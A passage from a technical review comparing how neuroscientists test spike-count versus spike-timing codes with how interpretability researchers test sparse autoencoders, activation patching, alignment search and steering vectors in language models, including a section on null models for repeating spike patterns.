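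The experimenters therefore tried a weighted count. They gave each spike in the first 250 milliseconds a weight of 1, tried 20 weights for each of the next two 250-millisecond periods, and chose the combination that best reproduced the monkeys' judgements. A smoother version, with full weight for 230 milliseconds and then a rapid decline, worked about as well. The weighted count matches the duration biases partly because the experimenters fitted it to them. *Duración variable de los estímulos vibrotáctiles y su efecto en el código* (Luna Almeida, 2013), a thesis built around the experiment, proposes that a more central process in the brain applies the weights.

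More independent support came from comparing correct trials with errors. If the monkey compares weighted counts, the difference between the two counts should favour the right answer more strongly on correct trials. Luna and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial has a more favourable difference than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 means no relationship. The probability was 0.54 when both vibrations lasted 500 milliseconds and 0.55 when one was shortened. Both values were statistically significant, and a small effect is expected from single cells in a large population. Weighted burst counts showed no significant effect.

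When one vibration lasted 750 milliseconds, the spike counts showed no significant effect either, and Luna and colleagues had no explanation for this. They also didn't compare the intervals between spikes on correct and incorrect trials. The evidence against an interval code is that it is too precise, that it doesn't predict the duration biases, and that the monkeys could also compare irregular vibrations, which have no steady interval to measure. Together these make a good case that the monkeys did not judge frequency from intervals, but none of them rules out the possibility that the brain uses different codes for regular and irregular vibrations.

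### Millisecond timing in the whisker system

A similar comparison in rats favoured timing. Zuo, Safaai and colleagues (2015), in *Complementary Contributions of Spike Timing and Spike Rate to Perceptual Decisions*, trained five rats to touch a surface with their whiskers and turn left or right depending on its texture. The surfaces were smooth or had grooves 1, 2 or 4 millimetres apart, and the rats chose correctly on about 77% of trials. During the task, the experimenters recorded from the primary and secondary touch areas of the cortex and used high-speed video to find when the whiskers made contact.

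A list of spike times also gives the number of spikes, so measurements of timing usually include the information in the count. Zuo and colleagues separated the two. Their rate score was the number of spikes in the first 50 milliseconds of a touch. For the timing score, they gave each moment in this window a positive or negative weight, chosen to distinguish the textures as well as possible. The weights averaged zero, so extra spikes spread evenly over the window would leave the timing score unchanged on average. One cell in the secondary area fired at nearly the same rate for every texture, but it responded to the 4-millimetre grooves mostly 5 to 10 milliseconds after contact and to the smooth surface mostly 12 to 20 milliseconds after contact. Its timing score distinguished these textures much better than its rate score did.

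The experimenters then decoded the texture from each touch and checked whether the rats chose correctly more often when the decoded texture was right. The table gives the difference in the rats' performance, in percentage points, between touches decoded correctly and incorrectly.

| Area | Rate | Timing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary touch area | 4.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Secondary touch area | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

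Timing was more closely linked to the rat's success than rate, but rate still contributed. In the primary area, a cell's rate and timing indicated opposite turns on 15% of touches, and the rat then made the turn indicated by timing 59% of the time. Mazzoni, Zuo and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier analysis, *Spike timing in rat somatosensory cortex contributes to behavior* (2013). When they added error trials to the data, the information about texture fell by 30% for spike patterns and about 15% for spike counts.

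These experiments come closer than the retinal test to measuring intersection information, but something else may still have affected both the signal and the choice. Rats move their own whiskers, so a badly placed touch could disturb spike timing in the recorded cells and also degrade the signal in whichever cells the rat relies on. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that, under natural conditions, variation caused by the rat's movements is hard to separate from variation inside the brain.

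### Why the answers differ between areas and tasks

Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, reached a conclusion more favourable to rate codes. They reviewed measurements from areas of the primate brain involved in vision, smell, taste, memory and reward, and found that most of the information was in the number of spikes in a short window. Spike timing within a cell's response and synchrony between cells added only a little. They also noted that a later cell could read such a code by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and that as little as 20 milliseconds of firing could be enough. This is evidence about what the spikes encode rather than what later cells use, but it removes much of the reason to look for a finer code in those areas.

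Part of the disagreement with the whisker results comes from the choice of window. Zuo and colleagues treated any information beyond the total spike count in a 50-millisecond window as timing. If one texture produces spikes in the first 20 milliseconds and another in the next 20, their method would class the difference as timing, but spike counts in two successive 20-millisecond windows would also capture it. Some of their signal was finer than that, however, since shuffling spike times within 2-millisecond windows in the primary area, or 5-millisecond windows in the secondary area, removed a significant amount of information.

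The timing precision of sensory encoding also depends on the stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues report that it tends to be a few times finer than the fastest changes in the stimulus. A whisker that catches and slips on a groove moves within milliseconds, while a still picture does not change. Precision is a few milliseconds or less in the sense organs and the thalamus, a relay on the way to the cortex, and usually coarser in the cortex itself. The retina has to send everything the animal sees through a limited number of cells. Nirenberg suggests that this may need an especially rich code, and that other parts of the brain may use different ones.

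Even in the same area, a change of task can change which code the recordings support. In *Neuronal Activity in Rat Barrel Cortex Underlying Texture Discrimination*, von Heimendahl, Itskov and colleagues (2007) trained rats to tell rough surfaces from smooth ones. Rough surfaces produced more spikes on average, and the researchers proposed firing rate as the fundamental code. One of them, Mathew Diamond, later worked on the study by Zuo and colleagues, which used several groove spacings and separated timing from rate. Timing can matter in monkey touch cortex too. *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex* found that rate and timing together in monkey cells predicted how people perceive textures better than either did alone.

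Animals may also ignore precise timing that is available in their neurons' spikes. McGuire, Telian and colleagues (2016), in *Short Time-Scale Sensory Coding in S1 during Discrimination of Whisker Vibrotactile Sequences*, trained rats to distinguish sequences of whisker movements. About half of the units they recorded in the primary touch area followed the sequences at timescales of 20 milliseconds or less, but the rats seemed to judge by the average speed over 150 milliseconds. *Neural Responses in the Primary Auditory Cortex of Freely Behaving Cats* reported a similar result by comparing neural responses with the cats' ability to tell apart trains of clicks. The spike times of a third of the recorded units were enough to distinguish every click rate, yet the cats did worse at slow click rates, as the firing rates of the same units predicted.

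Together, the experiments make it hard to defend a single code for the whole nervous system. A claim that spike counts or spike times carry the message has to be specific to an area, task and time window, and we can infer little about one combination from evidence about another.

### The substitution test in language models

A researcher can run a version of the elimination test on a language model by replacing an activation with only what a candidate unit preserves. To test the claim that one direction matters, the researcher keeps the projection onto that direction and sets everything else to its average. To test the claim that the norm doesn't matter, the researcher rescales every vector to the same norm. For a sparse autoencoder, the replacement is the reconstruction ĥ. The researcher then runs the rest of the network and measures how much worse its predictions become.

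The first condition of the retinal test, access to all the relevant cells, is much easier to meet in a language model. Later layers receive information about the text only through the residual stream, much as the brain receives the retina's signals only through the optic nerve. Replacing the residual stream vector at every token position at a given layer therefore leaves no other route for that information. Replacing the vectors at only some positions, or only the output of one component, leaves other routes open.

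The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Because the raw increase is hard to interpret, many researchers put it on a scale, for which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

CE recovered = (CE_zero − CE_recon) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE_clean is the intact model's loss, CE_recon is its loss with the reconstruction, and CE_zero is its loss when zeros replace the whole vector. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it is no better than zeros. But zeroing the residual stream at a layer damages the model so much that high scores are easy to get. If the intact loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2, the score is 97%, even though the extra loss of 0.2 means that the probability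 of the correct token is typically about 18% lower.

The raw increases are therefore more informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists them for nine models, five of which appear below. The last column gives the increase measured with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, restored to its original value.

| Model | Intact loss | Added by the SAE | Added with the main component restored |
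|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.96 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.51 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.88 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

With the SAE in place, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has a loss of 3.20, slightly worse than the intact 1.4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The reconstruction therefore erases about as much performance as the larger model gained from being five times the size.

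### What a shortfall refutes

The two tests use different decoders, so their failures mean different things. In the retinal test, the experimenters looked for the best decoder they could build. In the substitution test, the decoder is the rest of the model, with its weights fixed. Suppose a researcher replaced every activation vector h with −h. No information would be lost, since a new decoder could reverse the signs, but the model's predictions would probably get much worse because its later layers were trained on h. A rise in loss can therefore mean that the replacement discarded information the model needs, or that it kept the information in a form the later layers can't use. The data processing inequality rules out a code only in the first case.

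*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for training an SAE so that simple readouts refitted to the reconstruction give nearly the same results as readouts fitted to the original activations. The paper's guarantees cover only these refitted readouts, and do not imply that the model's own fixed weights can use the reconstruction. Testing the reconstruction with both the model's original later layers and newly trained ones would help to identify the cause of a shortfall. If the new layers did well where the original ones did badly, the information would still be in the reconstruction. If both did badly, that would be evidence that information had been lost, though a better training method might still recover it.

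The shortfall also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), a new method for choosing the active latents raised loss on GPT-2 Small less than the other methods tested, at every dictionary size. Restoring a single dominant direction removed 43.8% of the shortfall in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B. Shrinkage can also add to the shortfall.

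Another possible cause is a mismatch between the text used to train the SAE and the text used to test it. *Line of Sight* (2025) describes SAEs for a model that takes both images and text. Replacing the activations at image tokens only slightly reduced the model's accuracy on questions about pictures. Replacing them at all tokens reduced accuracy to near chance and made the model's answers incoherent. The researchers suspected this happened because they had trained the SAEs mainly on image captions and simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. They took the small drop at image tokens as a sign that the SAEs captured visual features well. But the text tokens may already have picked up information about the image in earlier layers, and replacing activations only at image tokens would leave that information intact.

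A shortfall refutes the claim that a particular dictionary preserves, in usable form, everything the later layers need for a particular set of inputs. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of the dictionary's latents, or that no other sparse dictionary would do better. It is even further from refuting the linear representation hypothesis, since the SAE may have found the wrong directions or too few of them.

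Success is more informative here than in the retina, because it shows that the model's actual readout can use what the replacement keeps. But it doesn't identify the unit, because the values of all the individual neurons reproduce the activation vector exactly and so pass with no loss, as do the coordinates along any other complete set of axes. A low loss is impressive only if the replacement discards a lot, so comparisons between SAEs should hold the number of active latents constant. Averages can also hide important failures. If a reconstruction omits a feature that matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

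## What does it show when changing a unit changes behaviour?

In the substitution test, a researcher keeps one part of the activity and discards the rest. A researcher can also change one part, leave the rest alone and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, that part has some causal influence, which recordings alone cannot establish. But the intervention may work by a route that the system never uses on its own. Neuroscientists met this problem when they stimulated brains with electrodes and light, and interpretability researchers have since met it in language models.

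### Replacing a vibration with current

The laboratory that ran Luna and colleagues' vibration experiments had already stimulated the cortex in 1998, in monkeys trained on the same kind of frequency comparison. The experimenters placed fine electrodes in the primary touch area, among cells that fire in step with a vibration. They then replaced the second vibration with a train of current pulses through the electrodes, so the monkey had to compare a vibration on its finger with direct stimulation of its cortex. Both frequencies changed from trial to trial. The monkeys still judged reliably which was higher, and their answers were indistinguishable from those they gave to two real vibrations.

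Some of the pulse trains were irregular. Ten pulses in half a second, for example, can come every 50 milliseconds or at uneven intervals, and the average frequency is 20 Hz either way. The monkeys did almost equally well with both, so they did not need a steady interval to judge frequency. This result fits a spike count code, but it also fits others, such as a count of synchronized volleys. A current pulse makes many nearby cells fire almost together, so a train with more pulses produces both more spikes and more volleys. A later brain area would therefore reach the same judgments by counting either.

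The monkeys had learned the task with real vibrations, so the current probably fed into a process their brains already used for touch. The result is therefore better evidence about normal perception than one from animals trained only with electrical pulses.

### Timing differences that rats can learn to use

Yang, DeWeese and colleagues (2008) report experiments of this second sort in *Millisecond-scale differences in neural activity in auditory cortex can drive decisions*, in which rats learned to detect delays of 1 to 15 milliseconds between electrical pulses. Researchers already knew that cells in the auditory cortex could follow sounds with millisecond precision, but not whether the rest of the brain could act on differences that small.

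To test whether hearing is special, Yang and Zador (2012), in *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, compared areas by the same method. The shortest detectable delay was much longer in visual cortex than in the touch area. Differences between the eye, the ear and the whiskers could not explain this, because the experiment stimulated the cortex directly. A conference abstract, Yang and Zador's *Differential sensitivity of different sensory cortices to behaviorally relevant timing differences* (2010), reports that rats could not detect a 5-millisecond delay in visual cortex, so the limit there lies between 5 and 15 milliseconds. Timing differences between distant areas can also guide behaviour. In *Synchronization Across Sensory Cortical Areas by Electrical Microstimulation*, rats learned to tell synchronous from asynchronous stimulation of the same sites in visual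 and touch cortex.

Yang and Zador also clipped some rats' whiskers. These rats were at first worse at using fine timing in the touch area, but training partly restored the ability. The shortest delay an animal can detect therefore depends on its experience, including the training the experiment requires, so that training may have produced some of the sensitivity Yang and Zador measured.

### Artificial smells and a desynchronized bee

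In *Manipulating synthetic optogenetic odors reveals the coding logic of olfactory perception*, Chong, Moroni and colleagues (2020) controlled both which units were active and when. They shone light on chosen spots of the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, in mice whose smell receptor cells respond to light. Each spot collects signals from receptors of one type. The mice learned to recognize a particular sequence of spots as they would an odour. The researchers then replaced some spots or shifted their timing, and measured how much recognition declined.

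Both kinds of change impaired recognition. *Synthetic odors created by activating brain cells help neuroscientists* (Chong, 2020), a plain account of the work, explains that changing the order could make the smell unrecognizable, while changes late in the sequence mattered little. The model that best predicted the mice's behaviour compared each pattern with a learned template. Each spot contributed separately to the match, and earlier spots counted for more. Behaviour depended on the timing of the spots relative to one another, and hardly at all on when the sequence began within a sniff. A readout that compares the spots with each other doesn't need to measure time from the start of the stimulus.

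The experiment varied several features of the same pattern, so it could show how much each contributed, whereas the rat experiments found only a threshold. The review *Olfactory Optogenetics* notes that the experiment did not measure the smallest change a mouse can perceive. The experiment also used an invented smell, and a mouse that has learned a sequence of light spots may rely on their order because order was a dependable cue in training.

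Stopfer and colleagues had avoided this difficulty in 1997 by removing a natural feature instead of adding an artificial one. When a honeybee smells something, groups of cells in its antennal lobe, the insect counterpart of the olfactory bulb, fire in synchronized waves. The researchers abolished this synchrony with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks one type of inhibition, and tested how well the bees could tell real odours apart. The treated bees confused chemically similar odours but could still distinguish dissimilar ones.

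This is more direct evidence that the bee normally uses synchrony, provided the drug changed nothing else that matters. The bees could still distinguish dissimilar odours, so the drug didn't cause a general failure of smell or learning. But it may still have caused a milder loss of some other information. Similar odours are harder to distinguish, so almost any damage to the signal would impair performance on them first.

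### Activity that never occurs naturally

Stimulating neurons with an electrode or a spot of light rarely reproduces the activity that a sensory stimulus evokes. Neighbouring cells often respond to the same touch at different times, and Panzeri and colleagues warn that driving them all together alters the information they carry in unpredictable ways. Imaging of the rat whisker system has also shown that electrical stimulation of the thalamus activates a larger area of cortex than a real touch does, and that this activity is misaligned with the cortical column to which the stimulated site projects.

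Animals can even make better use of artificial activity than of the activity a real stimulus evokes. *Tactile frequency discrimination is enhanced by circumventing neocortical adaptation* compared how well rats discriminated the frequencies of whisker vibrations and of light pulses delivered directly to the touch cortex. Cortical cells adapt to repeated vibrations, by an amount that depends on the frequency, but they did not adapt to the light. The rats discriminated frequencies better with the light, so their performance with it would overestimate how well they do by ordinary touch.

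A successful stimulation experiment shows that later stages of processing can respond to a difference in neural activity, but not that they normally do. A failed experiment is also ambiguous. Rats that can't detect a 5-millisecond delay between pulses from two electrodes in visual cortex might still use delays that short between particular cells, which the current is too imprecise to reproduce.

Researchers can disturb the circuit that controls timing while the animal deals with a real stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues describe a study that manipulated cells in a deep layer of the touch cortex. The manipulation acted through a particular inhibitory circuit to change how precisely the area encoded whisker movements. Activity in the same layer also affected how quickly the animals responded in a texture task. As with the honeybees, the conclusion depends on how selective the manipulation was.

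### Patching and steering

Researchers who study language models can do something no electrode allows. They can run the same input twice and change a single quantity in the second run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the usual measure, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | z ← z₂)

Here x is the input, z is a part of the network, z₁ is the value it normally takes for that input, and z₂ is the value the researcher puts in its place. The output measure m might be the difference between the scores of two possible answers. z₂ can be zero, the average of z over many inputs, or the value z takes on another input.

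Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", substituting the stored activation. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

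The same method works for a single direction v. If p_A and p_B are the projections of the two activations onto v, the patched activation is

h′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

In steering, the researcher adds a fixed vector s, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αs, and looks for a change in what the model writes. This usually changes both the norm and the direction of the activation, so a successful steering vector doesn't by itself show which of the two mattered.

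Either method can produce activations that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods, and mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Patching can do this even though it borrows values from a real run, because it combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and that combination may never occur.

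### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output always equals its input, and the third neuron carries that signal. The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run on x = 5.

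| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly, although its direction combines a neuron that has no effect with one that never varies. The first neuron's value differs between the two runs, so the projection onto the direction differs too. Adding that difference along the direction changes both neurons and sets the second to 2, a value it never takes on real inputs. Patching both neurons completely has no effect, because the second is zero in both runs. An analyst who looked only at the successful patch would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output.

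Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They searched the hidden neurons of an MLP block that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream just after that block. In the table, "row part" means what is left of the direction after removing the part that has no effect through the next weights.

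| What the researchers patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, row part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, row part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a larger fall means it prefers the wrong one. In the MLP block, changing one direction had a far larger effect than changing all the neurons together, but most of that effect disappeared without the part of the direction that the next weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream kept its effect. MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem because they have more neurons than outputs. This one has 3,072 neurons and passes on only 768 numbers, so the next weights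 ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, objected to both the concept of an interpretability illusion and the evidence for it. They applied the row-part test to the small network's third neuron, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the right answer. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8, compared with 5 under the full patch, so the test would reject the correct direction as an illusion.

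That number depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the row part at its original length, which is less than one. Patching along a direction requires restoring the row part to length one, and the output then reaches 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction affects this network's output and both row parts lie along it. Without the rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the correct one. So the objection holds for the small network under either calculation, because the test cannot identify the right direction there. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the axes gives the misleading direction the third neuron's role. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

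Wu and colleagues also read the GPT-2 result as a failed search. Switching 4.2% of answers is a small effect for a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and they report about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in preference is the better measure, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three components with an effect this large would be enough to switch the answer.

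Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, and they see a direction that includes some of this variation as a fact about how the network represents things. This is reasonable if the claim is that changing the direction can control the output, but less convincing as a claim that the network normally sends the information that way. Patching every neuron in the MLP block gave later layers the block's full output for the other sentence, and the preference for the right name did not fall. The effect of the single direction therefore came from a combination of activations that the block doesn't normally produce.

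Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem, though. Patching the third neuron in the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since the first and third neurons are equal for every input. This does no harm because the output doesn't depend on the first neuron. The distance between an artificial activation and the natural ones is therefore a poor guide to whether an experiment has gone wrong.

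Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this on a large scale. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every test prompt but could fire if an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. They then switched the pathways off to check which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase about a king or queen. Successful interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful ones did. DAS uses gradient descent to find an intervention that changes the answer, whether or not it works through a hidden pathway. When DAS was trained on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes in this task came mainly through pathways whose effects showed up as unusual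 activity in single neurons.

Liu and Chen then proposed a check that forces each later neuron to stay within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers barred DAS from the directions where the real signal was likely to be, and about 30% of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement at the final token depended on out-of-range activity. Ordinary patching in the older models therefore seems mostly safe from the visible kind of pathway, but it is unknown how common the less visible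 kind is.

### When the mapping does the work

DAS also assumes that the target variable lies along a direction or in a flat subspace. Some features may be curved or have a more complicated shape, so more flexible searches are a natural next step. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed the problem with unlimited flexibility in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher first learns an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the network's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then replaces these coordinates with their values from another input, converts back to activations and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer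 matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Every answer must also be reachable from every layer, and the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers. Each activation then identifies its input exactly, so the map can act as a lookup table. For each swap, it can convert the result back to an activation from which the network gives the required answer, so the match reflects computation in the map rather than in the network.

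The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of name-completion sentences as Makelov and colleagues, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map was near-perfect throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

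The paper's own results partly answer this objection. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low, which suggests that the maps had memorized facts about particular names. Testing on inputs that differ systematically from the training set should therefore catch many false matches.

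Another reply is to allow only linear maps, whose accuracy followed the model's own ability much more closely. Sutter and colleagues found this argument appealing but said they could not justify it formally, and they found that even linear maps sometimes did better than the network. The restriction also assumes part of what the researcher may want to test. If a linear map succeeds on a trained network, fails on an untrained one and still works on new names, that is good evidence that the variable is available in linear form. If no linear map succeeds, the network may still use the variable in a form that only a nonlinear map could find, but allowing nonlinear maps brings back the risk that the map, rather than the network, is solving the task.

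### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Steering involves much less searching. In contrastive activation addition, a common method, the researcher collects pairs of examples in which one shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user, and the other doesn't. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations in each pair. It often shifts behaviour in the intended direction on average, but for many behaviours the effect varies widely between inputs. On some inputs it is negligible or the opposite of what the researcher wanted. Steering at high strength can also make the text worse.

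In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it, where 1 would mean the same direction. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32. Averaging produces a steering vector in both cases, but the second vector describes neither of its pairs well.

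Steering also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along the steering direction. If the two groups overlap along that direction, the same push may move one example across the boundary but have little effect on another. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but they are correlations across datasets in one model. Pairs that differ in many irrelevant ways would also give inconsistent differences, even if the model did represent the behaviour along a single direction.

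Braun's comparison of seven ways of writing the training prompts bears more directly on the choice of units. For the same behaviour, the seven versions produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions, yet the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The vectors may share a component that produces most of the effect, or the model may respond similarly to several directions. In either case, a researcher who had tried only one version would have seen its vector change the behaviour and could easily have taken that direction for the model's own unit.

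## How can real structure be told from chance?

A search through enough data will turn up patterns even if nothing in the system produces them. Distributed alignment search can try a vast number of directions, and a sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands of latents, so some directions or latents could match a concept by chance. Researchers therefore need to know what the same search would find without the structure they claim. They can estimate this with a null model, which is artificial data or a randomized system that lacks that structure but keeps other properties of the original. Neuroscientists spent years arguing over how to build null models for spike patterns that seemed to repeat with millisecond precision.

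### Repeating patterns in monkey cortex

If a brain can replay the same sequence of spikes seconds or minutes later, precise timing may carry information over much longer periods than a single response. In *Spatiotemporal firing patterns in the frontal cortex of behaving monkeys*, Abeles, Bergman and colleagues recorded up to ten cells at once. Allowing for timing errors of 1 to 3 milliseconds, they found more repeating patterns than they expected by chance in 30 to 60% of the cases they examined.

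Chance alone can produce many repeated patterns. Suppose eight cells each fire 20 spikes per second for a minute. Their 9,600 spikes form about 4.5 million groups of three that fit within 192 milliseconds. At a resolution of 3 milliseconds, these groups can form only about 1 million different patterns, so the average pattern would occur more than four times even if the cells fired at random.

Baker and Lemon (2000), in *Precise spatiotemporal repeating patterns in monkey primary and supplementary motor areas*, recorded two to nine cells at a time while monkeys performed a gripping task, and found large numbers of repeating spike patterns in all 11 recordings. As a null model, they generated artificial spike trains whose firing rates rose and fell as the real ones had, and whose intervals between spikes had the same distribution, but whose exact spike times were random. The artificial trains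 contained about as many repeats as the real ones, and slightly more for complex patterns of 7 to 11 spikes.

The real patterns also tended to occur at particular phases of the grip, and the artificial patterns followed the grip in the same way, because cells that fire faster produce more patterns of every kind. This timing could easily be mistaken for evidence that the real patterns had a function.

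The null model had to reproduce changes in firing rate during the task. Suppose that several unrelated cells each average 10 spikes per second, but all fire at 20 per second in the same half of the task and stay silent in the other. Two such cells will fire in the same millisecond twice as often as two cells with a steady rate of 10, and seven such cells will all fire together 64 times as often as seven steady ones. A null model with steady rates would make these rate changes look like precise coordination.

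### Cortical songs and shuffled voltages

In 2004, Yuji Ikegaya, Gloster Aaron and colleagues looked for repeated patterns in the voltage of single cortical cells. Each cell receives input from hundreds or thousands of others, so its voltage reflects the activity of a large network. The team recorded cells in slices of mouse cortex and in anaesthetized cats, and found thousands of pairs of voltage stretches, each about a second long, that closely resembled each other. Some of the inputs repeated after several minutes with their timing preserved to within a millisecond. The team also imaged hundreds of cells at once in slices and saw groups of cells repeatedly become active in the same order. Some of these sequences themselves recurred in a fixed order, and the team called these longer series "cortical songs".

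One null model for the single-cell recordings placed only the large inputs on a flat baseline and shuffled the times between them. The shuffled traces contained far fewer repeats than the recordings.

In *Stochastic Emergence of Repeating Cortical Motifs in Spontaneous Membrane Potential Fluctuations* (2007), Mokeichev, Okun and colleagues, including Ilan Lampl from the 2004 study, suspected that this shuffling had destroyed too much of the data's structure. If one large input tends to follow another after a typical delay, shuffling the delays removes that short-term regularity. The real trace will then contain more repeats than the shuffled one even if the network never replays a second-long sequence.

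They recorded five cells in the whisker area of anaesthetized rats, found many convincing repeats, and compared them with three new null models.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 method: shuffle the times between large inputs | Shape and order of the inputs | All regularity in their timing |
| Interval shuffling: cut the trace into pieces shorter than 500 ms and reorder them | Voltages, shapes and timing within each piece | Order over longer times |
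| Phase randomization: shift each frequency in the trace by a random amount | Strength of each frequency | Shapes and sequences of inputs |
| Simulated cell with random inputs | Roughly the same frequencies and range of voltages | Any coordination among inputs |

All three new null models produced about as many repeats as the recordings, and the repeats matched about as closely. On average, the ten best matches in each recording scored 8% higher than those in the interval-shuffled data, and the difference across all matches was 2%. Mokeichev and colleagues attributed such small differences to imperfections in the shuffling. The time between a pattern and its repeat also averaged about a third of the recording's length, as expected for two moments chosen at random.

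A negative result means little if the search would have missed real repeats. Researchers checked for this by inserting copies of a one-second stretch at 20 random places in a recording. The search easily distinguished this recording from shuffled versions of it, so they concluded from the negative result on the real data that its repeats had arisen by chance.

### The detector matters too

Ikegaya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Significance of Precisely Repeated Intracellular Synaptic Patterns*, accepted part of the criticism. In new recordings from living mice, they too found no more repeats than chance would produce. They also reanalyzed the 2004 data and found more repeats than in the phase-randomized and simulated versions, but they gave this result little weight. Phase randomization destroys the shape of each input, so a real trace would look more repetitive even if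 its inputs arrived at random. The simulation does not preserve the short two-input regularities that had made the 2004 shuffling suspect.

Ikegaya and colleagues considered interval shuffling a much better test, but found a problem with the detector that both groups had used. It began by comparing stretches exactly one second long, the same length as the pattern that Mokeichev and colleagues had inserted. Ikegaya and colleagues inserted an 850-millisecond pattern about every 10 seconds into a 190-second trace. The detector could not distinguish the result from shuffled versions, even though the trace contained 171 pairs of identical patterns.

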